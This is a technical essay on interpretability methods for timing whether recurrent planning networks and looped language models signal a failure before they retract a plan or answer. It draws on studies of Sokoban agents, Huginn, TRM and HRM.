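| A | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| D | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| E | 4 | 11 | +7 |

In three of the five runs, the network dropped the plan before the failure signal appeared. Yet the median failure signal is at tick 5 and the median retraction at tick 8, and the failure signal leads by 2 ticks on average. A plot of the two averaged readouts would show the failure signal rising well before the plan fell.

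Averaging also makes sudden changes look gradual. If a readout jumps from 0 to 1 at a different tick in each run, the average rises smoothly even though no single run does. The improvement that Bush and colleagues report over 15 ticks is an average over 1,000 episodes, so individual plans could have approached the right answer gradually or switched to it suddenly, and the average doesn't show when any particular plan was revised.

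When runs are averaged, variation in a signal's onset can look like a difference in its strength. People's brains produce an electrical response just after a mistake, and its average peak is larger when they have been told to be accurate than when they have been told to be fast. *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions* argues that the response may be more consistently timed from trial to trial rather than stronger. In the same way, a failure signal that always began at the same point in the level would look stronger in an average than one whose timing varied, even if both were equally strong in every run. Aligning the runs by their retractions before averaging reduces this problem for the plan, but lead times have to be measured in single runs.

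### What to compare the lead times with

Positive leads may mean little, even when calculated correctly. If the failure probe tends to fire around tick 5 in every level and most retractions happen around tick 8, the typical lead will be about +3 whether or not the two are related. Such coincidences are likely. Scalena and colleagues found that when a model solved the same problem several times, its provisional answers appeared at similar points in the reasoning, with about half the spread found when the positions were shuffled across problems.

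One control is to shuffle the events, pairing the failure signal from one level with the retraction from another. This can't test the average lead, because shuffling changes neither the average failure onset nor the average retraction time. Suppose failure signals begin at ticks 3, 6 and 9 and the matching retractions at ticks 5, 8 and 11, so each lead is +2. Pairing each retraction with the next event's failure signal, and the last retraction with the first failure signal, gives leads of −1, −1 and +8, which still average +2. Shuffling does change the spread of the leads. If the real leads are much more tightly grouped than the shuffled ones, the two signals go together from event to event.

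A researcher needs *matched events* to find out whether the failure signal is specific to retractions. Each retraction is matched with a moment at the same tick of another level, when the network kept a sound plan of similar length that passed a similar wall. If the failure probe fires nearly as often before these moments as before retractions, it is probably responding to the wall or the time elapsed. A second set of matched events, in which the network kept a plan that had failed, would show how often the signal appears without a retraction.

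In any comparison, the shuffle should keep each recorded trace intact, because neighbouring ticks resemble each other and scrambling them would make the real data look too orderly. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* does this by randomly flipping the sign of each participant's entire time course. To estimate uncertainty, the researcher should resample whole levels, because retractions in the same level are not independent. Zhang and colleagues similarly resampled whole runs of text instead of single tokens.

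### Two networks that put the rules to the test

None of these rules deserves much trust until someone has tested it on a network where the correct order is known. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) provide such a case in *Inside the Loop*, where they trained small transformers on a task called permutation traversal. The input lists the arrows of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops, and the model has to output the node where the walk ends. Each hop depends on the one before, so the intermediate nodes have a natural order. Training never rewarded the model for representing those nodes.

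The main model was *looped*, meaning that it applied one block of four layers eight times. After every layer, the researchers trained a probe for each node on the walk and subtracted the accuracy of a control probe, trained on shuffled labels, from the probe's accuracy. A node's onset was the first layer at which this difference reached 0.5. For a four-hop walk in one trained model, the nodes became decodable in the right order, at layers 8, 11, 15 and 16. In the other looped models of this design, the nodes that became decodable also did so in order. An earlier measurement of the same model, taken only at the end of each loop, had put both the third and final nodes at layer 16, so it missed that the third came first.

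Sesodia and colleagues then used patching to test whether the model used these states. They ran a second question about the same ring with a different starting node, copied its activations at the answer position into the first run after a given loop, and let the remaining loops finish. In two of three models, every answer switched to that of the second question once they copied the activations after the second loop. In the third model, this happened only once they copied them after the sixth. In a harder version, the two questions used different rings, so a model that works hop by hop should continue from the copied state and finish the walk on the first question's ring. Only one of five models did so more often than chance, in 19 percent of cases. The patching therefore confirms that the copied state affects the answer, but it is weaker evidence that each loop carries out the hop that the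 probe finds there.

The rule also failed in two models. One, with a different loop design, answered 99 percent of eight-hop questions correctly although nodes 2 to 7 never reached the threshold. If one of those nodes had been a failure signal, a researcher would have recorded it as absent. In the other, an ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers, the final node became decodable at layer 31, one layer before the third node, which should have come first. The network may take a route that skips the third node, or the probe for that node may just have been less sensitive.

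The most worrying result for the timing test is that a probe could still decode a node at half strength or more for about two loops after the walk had moved past it, even though the looped model's own output layer had almost stopped producing that node. If retracted plans also remain decodable after the model has abandoned them, a probe will date retractions too late and overstate how far in advance the network detected failure.

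In the other case, *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the released maze network of Bansal and colleagues on 32 mazes of 9×9 squares. Without intervention, the network solved all of them by iteration 25 and kept them solved up to iteration 120. The researchers defined each output pixel's *answer arrival* as the last iteration at which its prediction changed, which was 6.2 on average. They then ran the network again and froze the internal state behind each pixel from its answer arrival onwards.

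| When the pixel's state was frozen | Mazes solved, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| At answer arrival | 0 |
| 1 iteration later | 3 |
| 2 iterations later | 28 |
| 4 iterations later | 32 |

Storing each pixel's answer at its arrival, without freezing the internal states, gave correct solutions to all 32 mazes. So the answers were already correct at the point when the states had been frozen, but the rest of the network still needed the updates that followed.

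This check used one trained network and only 32 mazes of that size. Freezing a pixel's state also does not fully fix its prediction, because the output depends on neighbouring pixels too. But Zhou and colleagues found the same in looped transformers, on a task where every correct intermediate answer can be calculated. Without freezing, one group of models got the final answer right every time. Freezing each position as soon as its answer was readable cut accuracy to 4.1 percent, and waiting two more loops before freezing brought it back to 99.8 percent.

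The last change of a readout therefore shows when an answer becomes readable, but the rest of the network may not be able to rely on the state behind it for another two to four iterations. A failure signal could have a similar delay. If it becomes readable at tick 5, the plan changes at tick 6, and other parts of the network can't use the signal until tick 8, then the lead time is +1 even though the signal came too late to cause the change.

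## Does the Sokoban network mark a dead end before it prunes the path?

The network probably marks a dead end before it prunes the path, at least when a planned route runs into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues found that negative activity at a wall can erase the route that led there, and that reversing this activity can keep the route in place. But nobody has yet timed the marking and the pruning tick by tick over many retractions.

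Bush and colleagues addressed this question by looking only at the plan. They give five more examples, from levels they built by hand, in which the plan changes from a short route to a longer one. They write that the agent "appears to realize" that the short route is infeasible.

In at least three of the five levels, the problem is where the agent can stand, since it has to be behind a box to push it. In one level, a short route takes a box up through a corridor, but the agent can't get below the box to push it. In another, the agent could push the box down into the corridor, but the box would then block its way to the side it has to push from next. The box would also cut the agent off from a second box and its target.

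These examples show only how the plan changes over time. Bush and colleagues decoded the plan once per step for six steps in three of the levels, and at every tick for two steps in the other two. To calculate a lead time, they would also have needed a readout of whether the current plan can work, and they did not train a probe for that.

The rise in plan quality over 15 extra ticks, which they found in all three layers, has the same limit. Accuracy can rise without retraction, because a plan also improves when the network adds missing squares to a correct route. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that their network's plan grew by about 1.4 squares in an ordinary step and about 2 when the agent was walking in circles, which seems to give the network more time to plan. Some of the improvement is therefore probably growth, and a rising average doesn't show how much, if any, came from retraction.

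### Walls that appear and disappear

Another set of examples comes closer to a timing test. In five levels, Bush and colleagues let the network start planning and then, after the first step, added a wall across its planned route. In all five, the network dropped the blocked route over the following steps and found another.

With this design, the researcher knows exactly when the plan failed, because the route worked until the new wall appeared in the network's input. But a delay between the wall's appearance and the retraction is almost guaranteed, and it shows only that the network responded to the wall, not whether some activity first marked the route as failed. Bush and colleagues also decoded these plans only once per step, so their results leave out anything that happened between decodings.

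In five other levels, the researchers instead removed a wall, which opened a shorter route while the old one still worked. The network switched to the shorter route in three levels and kept the old one in two. The old route hadn't failed in any of the three switches, yet in a readout of box routes they would look much like switches away from a blocked route.

When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, the network still planned routes for the boxes, but in some levels the whole plan vanished many steps later. They call this "an unexplained curiosity". A count of retractions would include these cases, although it is not clear what failure, if any, the network could have detected.

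### How the network builds and removes a path

Finding out what happens between the plan reaching the wall and its retraction requires examining the network's computation. In *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of their study of path channels, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this for the other network by reading its weights.

The network has 96 channels, 59 of which are path channels. Twenty of these hold planned box pushes, with each channel covering a single direction. Short-term channels predict roughly the next ten moves, while long-term channels hold moves further ahead. This lets the network plan for one box to cross a square going right and another to cross it later going down.

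Paths begin at the boxes and the targets, where the picture of the board directly activates the path channels. They then grow through *plan extension kernels*, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new value from the values around it. In a box-right channel, the forward kernel passes activity to the square on the right, where the box would land, and the backward kernel passes it to the square on the left, where the box would have come from. Paths therefore grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet. Weaker kernels handle turns by passing activity into the channel for another direction.

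When several directions compete for the same square, their short-term channels inhibit one another in a *winner-takes-all* fashion. In the level with two equally good routes, both were visible by the second tick, and the network had settled on a direction at the box's own square by the sixth. Long-term channels don't compete this way, so later moves are preserved until they are due.

The kernels that extend a path can also remove it. They add a weighted copy of the neighbouring square's value to each square, so a positive neighbour strengthens the square and a negative one weakens it. If a path ends at a wall square with a negative value, the last square of the path loses activity. Once that square is negative too, it weakens the one before it.

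A toy calculation shows how this unfolds. Three squares of a path start at 0.6, and the wall at the end stays at −0.8. In each update, a square keeps half of its own value and adds 0.7 times the previous value of its neighbour on the wall's side. (The real network has more connections and limits how large the values can get.)

| Update | Next to the wall | Two squares away | Three squares away |
|---|---|---|---|
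| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | −0.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −0.91 | −0.39 | 0.56 |
| 4 | −1.01 | −0.83 | 0.00 |

If a square counts as retracted once it has lost more than half of its starting value, the network retracts the three squares at updates 1, 2 and 4. The most distant square grows stronger at first because its neighbour still supports it.

The table also shows that the failure signal and the plan are values in the same channel, which complicates the timing test. When the square next to the wall turns negative, the network has retracted that square, and the same negative value will cause it to retract the next one. A researcher can therefore compare onsets at particular places, such as when the path runs into the wall and when the plan changes at the junction, but can't compare the failure signal with the plan over the whole board.

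This may be why Taufeeque and colleagues found no such signal in their 2024 study of the same network, when they trained a probe to read the value of each plan. The later analysis suggests that the network encodes this value in the strength of activity all along the path. A probe trained to detect a single number meaning "this plan has failed" could therefore find nothing, even in a network that reliably prunes blocked routes.

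### A path that runs into a wall

The best example of this mechanism is a 20-by-20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues designed to make the network backtrack. They label three of its squares D1, D2 and D3.

The network builds one path forwards from the box and another backwards from the target. The backward path reaches a junction at D1, where it can continue upwards or turn left. Because this path grows backwards, the box would arrive from above on the upward branch and from the left on the left branch. The kernels for straight lines have much larger weights than those for turns, so the upward branch wins the competition at D1.

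The upward branch is a mistake, because it would require the box to come out of a wall at D3. The branch meets a wall at D2, turns into the box-right channel and continues until it meets the wall at D3. The box-right channel is strongly negative there, and the negative value spreads back towards D2. This weakens the upward branch at D1 and lets the left branch become active. The left branch then grows until it meets the path from the box, completing a correct route.

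This is the sequence that dead-end filling lacks: the path goes into the blocked branch first and withdraws from it afterwards.

The published snapshots give only a rough idea of the timing. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides about the work by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, places the image with the negative wall value at step 5, tick 1, and the image with the corrected path at step 9, tick 1. Both counts start at zero, so these are the 17th and 29th ticks. The network therefore finished changing its route within 12 ticks of a moment when the wall value was already negative. But the wall value may have turned negative long before the 17th tick, and the upward branch may have collapsed early or late in the interval.

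An intervention provides better evidence that the wall value matters. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the negative values on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, so that −0.5 would become +0.5. The network no longer backtracked, and at the 29th tick its plan ran through the wall.

They conclude that negative activity at obstacles is the main cause of backtracking. The result does show that the network's choice of route in this level depends on the values at the wall. But taking the absolute value both removes activity that would suppress the path and adds activity that supports it. The added support could have pushed the path through the wall even if something other than the negative values would normally have pruned it. Setting the activity at the wall squares to zero would be a useful second test, because if the path survived, it would be due to the missing negative values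 alone.

### The test on 512 levels

A single hand-built level could be unusual, so Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the intervention on cases from 512 levels. They selected moments when a planned square's activity fell by more than half in one step, after a neighbouring square had been negative in the path channel. They then made that neighbour positive, and counted the intervention as a success if the planned square no longer lost activity.

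| Type of channel | Success rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1 percent | ±5.0 points |
| Short-term | 48.9 percent | ±3.3 points |

For long-term channels, this is strong evidence that the neighbour's value usually matters. It has the same weakness as the test at D3, because a positive neighbour actively supports the square, but it covers many levels the researchers did not design.

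The test can't show how often a negative value comes before a retraction, because the researchers selected only cases in which it did. Suppose the network sharply weakens a planned square 1,000 times, and a neighbouring square was negative beforehand in 300 of those cases. The researchers would test only those 300, and they could get the same 85 percent success rate if the number were 900. They also left out cases in which a neighbour was negative and the plan survived, which are needed to find out whether a negative neighbour predicts a retraction at all.

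The selection also used whole steps, so the lead in ticks is uncertain. The test covers only one link in the chain, from one square to the next. The neighbour need not have been a wall, so a success doesn't show that the negative value started at a dead end.

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure for short-term channels to other uses of negative values there. The network also uses them to suppress competing directions through the winner-takes-all mechanism and to avoid deadlocks, positions where a box is permanently stuck. They expect filtering out such cases to raise the success rate. This is plausible, particularly since long-term channels don't take part in the competition. Moves the agent has just made may also contribute to the lower figure, because the network cancels them mainly in the channels for upcoming moves.

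Whatever the explanation, the short-term result shows that timing alone is not enough to establish that the network detected a failure. In all of these cases, a negative neighbour appeared before the plan weakened. In about half of them, though, reversing the neighbour's sign did not save the planned square, so there was no causal support for counting them as detected failures.

### Dead ends with no wall in the way

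The wall mechanism detects one type of failure, a route that would take a box through an obstacle. Many dead ends in Sokoban don't involve such a route. For example, a box can be pushed into a corner without meeting an obstacle on the way.

The network has some information about these positions too. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues intervened with the box probe and changed the agent's action in about half of the cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5 percent. They attribute much of the gap to simple deadlocks. The network tends to resist a push that would leave a box against a wall when the box would later have to come away from it. It is not known where this information is in the network, or whether it appears before or after a bad route has formed.

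Bush and colleagues' hand-built levels raise a similar problem. A box's route may fail without running into a wall, because the agent can't get behind the box to push it. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, one set of channels finds routes for the boxes, and another copies those routes and finds a way for the agent to reach each box. A natural guess is that this type of failure first appears in the agent's channels, as a missing connection, and then spreads to the box's route. Nobody has traced that process, and it may differ between the two networks.

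The two networks seem to share their basic components with others of the same design. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and found path channels, extension kernels and inhibition between directions in most or all of them. The pruning mechanism is therefore probably common too, since it needs little more than these components and negative values at walls. But they tested pruning only in the original network.

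### Is the wall value there before the path arrives?

If the wall value is already negative when no path has come near, it is a static obstacle signal and not a failure signal.

The study doesn't settle this, but the network's equations show what to look for. The value of a channel on a square is

$$h = o \times \tanh(c)$$

where *c* is the value stored on that square and *o* is the output gate, a number that scales the stored value before other parts of the network receive it. In most LSTMs the output gate lies between 0 and 1. In this network it lies between −1 and 1, so it can also reverse the sign. Taufeeque and colleagues traced the negative value at D3 to this gate, which is strongly negative on wall squares.

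The gate receives the picture of the board directly, so it could be negative at every wall from the first tick. That alone wouldn't make *h* negative, because the gate only multiplies what the square has stored. Suppose the gate at a wall is −0.8. If the stored value is zero until a path arrives, *h* is also zero until then. If the path then raises the stored value to 0.7, *h* drops to −0.8 × tanh(0.7) ≈ −0.48. A negative *h* would then depend on both a wall and a path, as a failure signal requires.

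Suppose the wall square stores 0.5 even without a path. Then *h* starts at −0.37 and falls to −0.67 when a path adds 0.7 to the stored value. Most of the negative value would be a static obstacle signal, and only the drop of 0.30 would be a response to the plan.

The study's descriptions fit either possibility. The abstract of the conference version by Taufeeque and colleagues describes negative values in the channels at obstacles, which sounds static. The discussion section describes negative activity for invalid moves, such as moving into a wall, which sounds as if it depends on the move. The snapshots of D3 can't distinguish the two because they come from after the path had reached D3, when both would give a negative value.

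The safest event to time is therefore *contact*, the first tick at which the path is active on the square next to the wall and would have to continue through it. Contact depends on the plan even if the wall value doesn't. It also fits the case study, in which the path grew all the way to D3 and pruning began only after contact. Even if the wall value had been negative all along, that alone did not keep the path away.

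A researcher can then check whether the wall value changes when the path reaches the wall, using the same wall in a level where the path goes elsewhere as a control. If the value drops only when the path arrives, the onset of that drop can be used to calculate the lead time. If the value is the same in both levels, the network marks the wall but not its conflict with the plan, at least not on that square. The first sign of failure would then be the weakening of the path's last square.

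Many of the channels are shifted by a square or so relative to the board. Taufeeque and colleagues measured each channel's shift and corrected for it. Without that correction, a researcher could mistake the value at a floor square for the value at the wall beside it, and date the contact too early or too late.

### Dead ends further away should take longer

If pruning starts at the dead end and travels back along the path, the lead time should depend on how far it travels. This is a much stronger prediction than a positive lead time alone, because few other explanations would produce this pattern.

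Since each layer update carries information only one square further, a dead end six squares from a junction needs at least six updates, or two ticks, to affect the plan there. More generally, for a distance of *d* squares,

$$\text{lead time} \geq \frac{d}{3} \text{ ticks}$$

when the lead time runs from contact to the change at the junction.

The minimum applies if the signal passes through all three layers in turn. A signal that stays in one layer moves only one square per tick, because each layer runs once per tick. The negative value in the case study spread through the kernels of a single channel in the third layer, so one square per tick may be the more accurate speed for that path.

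| Distance from dead end to junction | Minimum lead time | Lead time within a single layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 squares | 1 tick | 3 ticks |
| 6 squares | 2 ticks | 6 ticks |
| 9 squares | 3 ticks | 9 ticks |

Even these figures may be optimistic. In the toy calculation, the third square lost its activity at the fourth update instead of the third, because the negative value first had to cancel the activity already there.

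Bush and colleagues have some evidence that their network needs more time when distances are longer, although they measured behaviour and not lead times. They built levels in which the agent starts next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target is the obvious move, but it blocks the corridor, and there is another box and target at the far end. They made corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares and let the network stand still for up to five steps before it moved.

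To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps respectively. Every four additional squares required about one more step, or nine updates. Information from the far end therefore moved at a little under half of the maximum speed. This estimate is rough because the researchers counted only whole steps.

The decoded plans suggest why. In the longest corridors, the network first planned to push the box onto the target while a path grew backwards from the far end. It dropped its first plan once this path reached the entrance, so the retraction came later when its apparent cause was further away. However, a growing path travelled down the corridor, not a negative value from a dead end. The experiment therefore supports the idea that distance matters, but it doesn't test the pruning mechanism.

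A direct test would have to measure the time to retraction from the moment the path meets the wall. A path takes longer to reach the end of a long corridor, so if timing started at the beginning of the level, retraction would come later in long corridors even if pruning were instantaneous. Adding a wall to a finished route, as Bush and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the path meets the wall as soon as the wall appears in the network's input. The researcher could place the wall at different distances from the junction and, as a control, add a wall beside the route, where it blocks nothing.

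The added wall should be more than about four squares from the junction. Taufeeque and colleagues calculated that the path channels respond directly to a nine-by-nine patch of the picture, so a junction can receive information about a nearby wall at the first update. Adding a wall changes the picture, so a junction within the patch could respond at once. The picture doesn't show the network's path, so when a growing path meets a wall that was already there, information about the contact still has to travel through the layers.

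In very long corridors, the pruning may stop before it reaches a distant junction. Plans in this network fade beyond 10 to 15 squares, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe the pruning as removing the last few steps of a path. Timing the retraction at every square, not only at the junction, would reveal this. It would also show whether the path disappears from the wall end first, as the mechanism predicts, or fades everywhere at once.

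The slope of the lead time against distance is also more robust than the lead time itself. If one readout is less sensitive than the other, it adds roughly the same delay at every distance, which shifts the whole line without changing its slope. However, if the signal weakens as it travels, the delay in crossing the threshold would grow with distance and make the slope look steeper than it is.

A flat line would count against pruning from the dead end. It would fit a plan change caused by competition at the junction, which should not depend on the length of the blocked branch. Leads below the minimum would be stronger evidence. If the plan changed one tick after contact at a distance of six squares, information about the contact could not have arrived in time through the layer updates.

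Information about the dead end could have arrived by one other route. The network combines each channel's average and highest values over the whole board and feeds the result back into its later computation. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a way for distant parts of the board to communicate quickly. In principle, it could carry a signal to every junction at once that a path somewhere has hit a wall.

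The pooled values are unlikely to signal a failure very precisely, because they carry no positions and so can't identify which of several paths has failed. On a ten-by-ten board, a change on one square moves the average by only a hundredth of that amount, and a new negative value usually leaves the maximum unchanged. In Bush and colleagues' corridors, the network still needed more time when the corridor was longer, despite having the same kind of pooling. A level with only one path under consideration could be an exception, because the signal reaching the junction wouldn't need to include where the contact had happened.

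To test whether the signal travels square by square or through the pooled values, a researcher could run a level up to the moment of contact, then hold the pooled values constant and let everything else continue as usual. If the lead times stay the same, the signal travelled square by square. If short leads at long distances disappear, the network was using the pooled values as a shortcut.

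## Do models that reason in hidden states notice a wrong answer before they replace it?

Some of these models replace wrong answers with right ones, but no study has yet found a separate sign of error before the change. In the Sokoban network, researchers knew where to look for one because a blocked route fails at a particular wall, but a language model choosing between four answers has no equivalent location. Researchers have mostly tracked which answer the model favors over time, and they can't tell from that alone why the answer changed.

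### Reading an answer after every pass

Huginn-0125, one of the most studied looped language models, has 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers first encode the text. A block of four layers then runs repeatedly, each time taking in its own previous output and the encoded text. Two final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. On its first pass, the block takes in random noise in place of a previous output, so it has no earlier answer to build on.

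The number of passes varied at random during training, so the final layers had to work with the block's output whenever it stopped. A researcher can therefore apply those layers after any pass to get the answer the model would have given at that point. The timing test treats the leading answer as the plan, so a researcher can read the plan without a probe.

The computation inside the block is harder to follow. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that in many looped models each layer of the block converges to its own *fixed point*, a state that further passes leave unchanged. Neighbouring layers will therefore have different states even when the answer is stable, so a researcher should compare each layer's state with its state one pass earlier.

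### How often Huginn changes its answer

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Jasmine Cui and Charles Ye gave Huginn 260 four-choice questions. They presented each question with its answers in 25 random orders, in case the model favoured a position, and recorded the probability of each answer after each of 30 passes. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model gave "fish" the highest probability in early passes, but "echinoderm", the correct answer, later overtook it.

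Huginn backtracked in 32 percent of cases when all the wrong options were plausible. The researchers counted a case as backtracking only if the old and new answers each led for at least three passes. They also ranked the wrong options by how similar they were in meaning to the question.

| Backtracks in which | Share |
|---|---|
| the model abandoned the most similar wrong option | 72 percent |
| the model abandoned the second most similar | 22 percent |
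| the model abandoned the least similar | 6 percent |
| the new answer was correct | 52 percent |

The first three shares add up to 100 percent, which leaves no share for cases in which the model abandoned a correct answer. Either there were no such cases, which would be remarkable, or the table omits them. The difference matters because a model that dropped correct answers almost as often as wrong ones would probably not be detecting errors.

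Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with a backtrack. Accuracy in those cases should be 52 percent, since the new answer is the final one by definition. The 34 percent is probably a relative increase, which would put accuracy in the other cases at about 39 percent. If it meant percentage points, their accuracy would be 18 percent, which is worse than guessing. A model that left a wrong answer and picked one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time, so the changes favour the correct answer, although 48 percent of them ended on a wrong one.

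The results are averages over the 25 orders, and it is unclear whether the three-pass rule was applied before or after averaging. If it was applied after, the averages may show some backtracks that did not occur in any single run.

Huginn also changes its output more than most looped models. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them as they wrote answers. Six settled 76 to 89 percent of tokens in the first pass on average, and a seventh settled 96 percent by the second. Huginn settled only 33 percent in the first pass and took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90 percent. Many of these tokens are presumably routine words, so hard choices may take longer. Still, most of the other models seem to make few later changes whose timing could be measured.

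### Was there any noticing?

Cui and Ye conclude that the model can "be wrong, notice, and recover". They measured the wrong answer and the recovery, but nothing that corresponds to noticing.

Their best evidence is the 72 percent figure. They suggest that the model first quickly matches on surface similarity, then rejects that match after a slower check. However, slow retrieval could produce the same pattern without a check. "Fish" resembles "starfish" and could gain probability within a few passes, while the fact that starfish are echinoderms might take longer to retrieve. "Echinoderm" would then overtake "fish" by scoring higher, much as A* switches to a better route even when nothing is wrong with the current one.

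Huginn's design makes this plausible because the block receives the question again on every pass. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that a concept Huginn has computed by the second or third pass stays readable through all sixteen. The repeated input, rather than the state carried between passes, keeps it readable. The question can therefore keep supporting an answer whether or not the model has evaluated the alternatives.

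One of Cui and Ye's experiments comes close to separating the two explanations by replacing the correct option with another wrong one. If "fish" loses merely because "echinoderm" outscores it, "fish" should remain the most probable answer when "echinoderm" is unavailable. If the model detects that "fish" is wrong, the probability of "fish" should fall anyway. In this version, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 passes and the model never settled on an answer. That fits detection slightly better, but the extra wrong option may have taken some of the probability. The study gives the backtracking rate only for the ordinary version, so it does not show whether the model first favored a tempting answer here and then dropped it.

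They also interpret the spread of probabilities as the model recognising its own uncertainty. They measured the spread by its *entropy*, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when the answers are close to equal. Entropy may look like a natural failure signal, since it often rises before an answer changes. But it has to rise if probability moves gradually from a strong favourite to another answer. In this invented example, the two remaining answers stay at 0.05 each:

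| Pass | "Fish" | "Echinoderm" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 11 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.26 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| 13 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.46 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.46 |

Entropy starts to rise at pass 11 and the leading answer changes at pass 14, which gives a lead time of +3. But the table shows only the change of answer, and a slower change would give a longer lead. Cui and Ye's other measure, the change in probabilities from one pass to the next, has the same problem. A failure signal needs to come from activity that could in principle stay the same while the answer changes.

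### Signals that don't come from the answer probabilities

A classifier that reads the hidden states directly would be a better candidate. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained one on Huginn's states to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUROC was close to 1.0 on primary-school mathematics problems and about 0.8 on programming problems. Versions trained on only the first few passes could already predict the outcome to some extent.

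This is a forecast, and its training labels depend on what happens later, as do Bush and colleagues' labels for Sokoban. If "fish" leads for ten passes before "echinoderm" wins, all ten passes carry the label "correct". Detecting the error would require labelling each pass by whether the answer at that pass is correct.

Du and colleagues ran the same problem from many random starting states, and only some runs reached the right answer. This method would be useful for such a test. A researcher could compare runs that drop "fish" with runs of the same question that keep it, so the question's difficulty couldn't explain any difference between them.

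The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) repeatedly revises its whole answer to a puzzle, and it already has the kind of labels this test needs. Its designers trained an extra output, the *Q head*, to predict after every step whether the current answer is completely correct. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) plots the Q head's score alongside the share of correct cells. On some puzzles, the network stays near a wrong answer for many steps and then suddenly reaches the right one. The Q score is negative while the answer is wrong, and it jumps at the same step as the share of correct cells.

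The score is negative before the correction, but its onset isn't useful for showing when the network notices an error, because the score is already negative early on, when the network may not have finished. It also stays negative in puzzles that the network never solves, so it doesn't predict when a correction will come. The score jumps to positive when the correct answer appears, so the jump marks success rather than failure. The score itself can't cause the correction because the network doesn't use it in normal operation, although the activity it is based on might contribute.

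Sghaier and colleagues also ran the network 100 times on a puzzle it had failed to solve, adding random noise at every step. In 8 runs, the network escaped to the correct answer. These runs succeeded because of the noise, so even if a negative score came before every escape, giving 8 positive lead times, the score would not have caused any of the escapes.

### Conflicts in a Sudoku grid

Sudoku makes it easier to define failure. A filled-in grid can't be right if any digit appears twice in a row, column or box. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the larger predecessor of TRM, revises its grid over up to 16 steps. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained probes to read such violations from the state of each cell. For HRM's high-level state, the accuracies were:

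| What the probe reads about a cell | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Its digit is repeated in the same row | 74.1 percent | 88.3 percent |
| Its digit is correct | 71.3 percent | 82.5 percent |
| Its digit was given in the puzzle | 99.6 percent | 97.2 percent |

The figures for columns and boxes are almost the same as those for rows. The probe for given digits works from the start because it reads a fixed feature of the puzzle, whereas the other two read features that depend on the current grid.

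In a separate set of 1,000 puzzles, HRM got 81.8 percent of cells right. If the probe's puzzles were similar, a classifier that answered "correct" for every cell would have been almost as accurate as the probe, which scored 82.5 percent. The violation figures need a similar comparison, because violations presumably become rarer as the grid improves, and always guessing "no violation" would then be right more often.

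The violation probes for rows, columns and boxes learned nearly the same direction in the activations, so HRM may have something like a general signal for repeated digits. This signal would depend on the current answer, as a failure signal should, but it would not identify which of two repeated digits is wrong.

Rodrigues and Kang then removed the probe directions from HRM's state. This had little effect on its answers, about the same as removing random directions, but setting the whole high-level state to zero at the last step lowered the share of correct cells by 26 points. So even if the readable violation signal preceded corrections, there would be little reason to think it caused them. HRM could also hold the same information in other directions, which this test would miss. Rodrigues and Kang measured overall accuracy, not whether HRM still corrected particular digits, and they did not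 compare the timing of the probe readings with when corrections happened.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error falls smoothly when averaged over many Sudokus, but not in single ones. In a typical hard puzzle, the error drops quickly at first, stays level for many steps, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never gets there. They also found that HRM can get stuck at a wrong fixed point, where further steps barely change the incorrect grid. When they started HRM near the right fixed point, it solved the puzzle in one or two steps.

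To see what keeps HRM there, they counted the conflicts in the grid:

$$E = \sum_{\text{rows, columns, boxes}}\;\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(0,\; n_d - 1)$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in a given row, column or box, so a row with three 5s adds 2. A valid solution has $E = 0$. In the example Ren and Liu examined, the wrong fixed point had fewer conflicts than the states around it. The count rose slightly as the model left that point, then fell to zero at the right answer. They caution that it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises this count.

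If HRM represents these conflicts, they are present the whole time it is stuck. Suppose a conflict signal begins at step 2 and the grid changes at step 12. The lead time is +10, but another puzzle might show the same signal from step 2 to step 16 without any correction. The presence of a conflict therefore can't explain why HRM escapes when it does. Comparing each correction with puzzles in which HRM stays stuck at the same step would show whether the signal strengthens only before a correction. The change may be hard to detect, because HRM can jump from one fixed point towards the other between two recordings.

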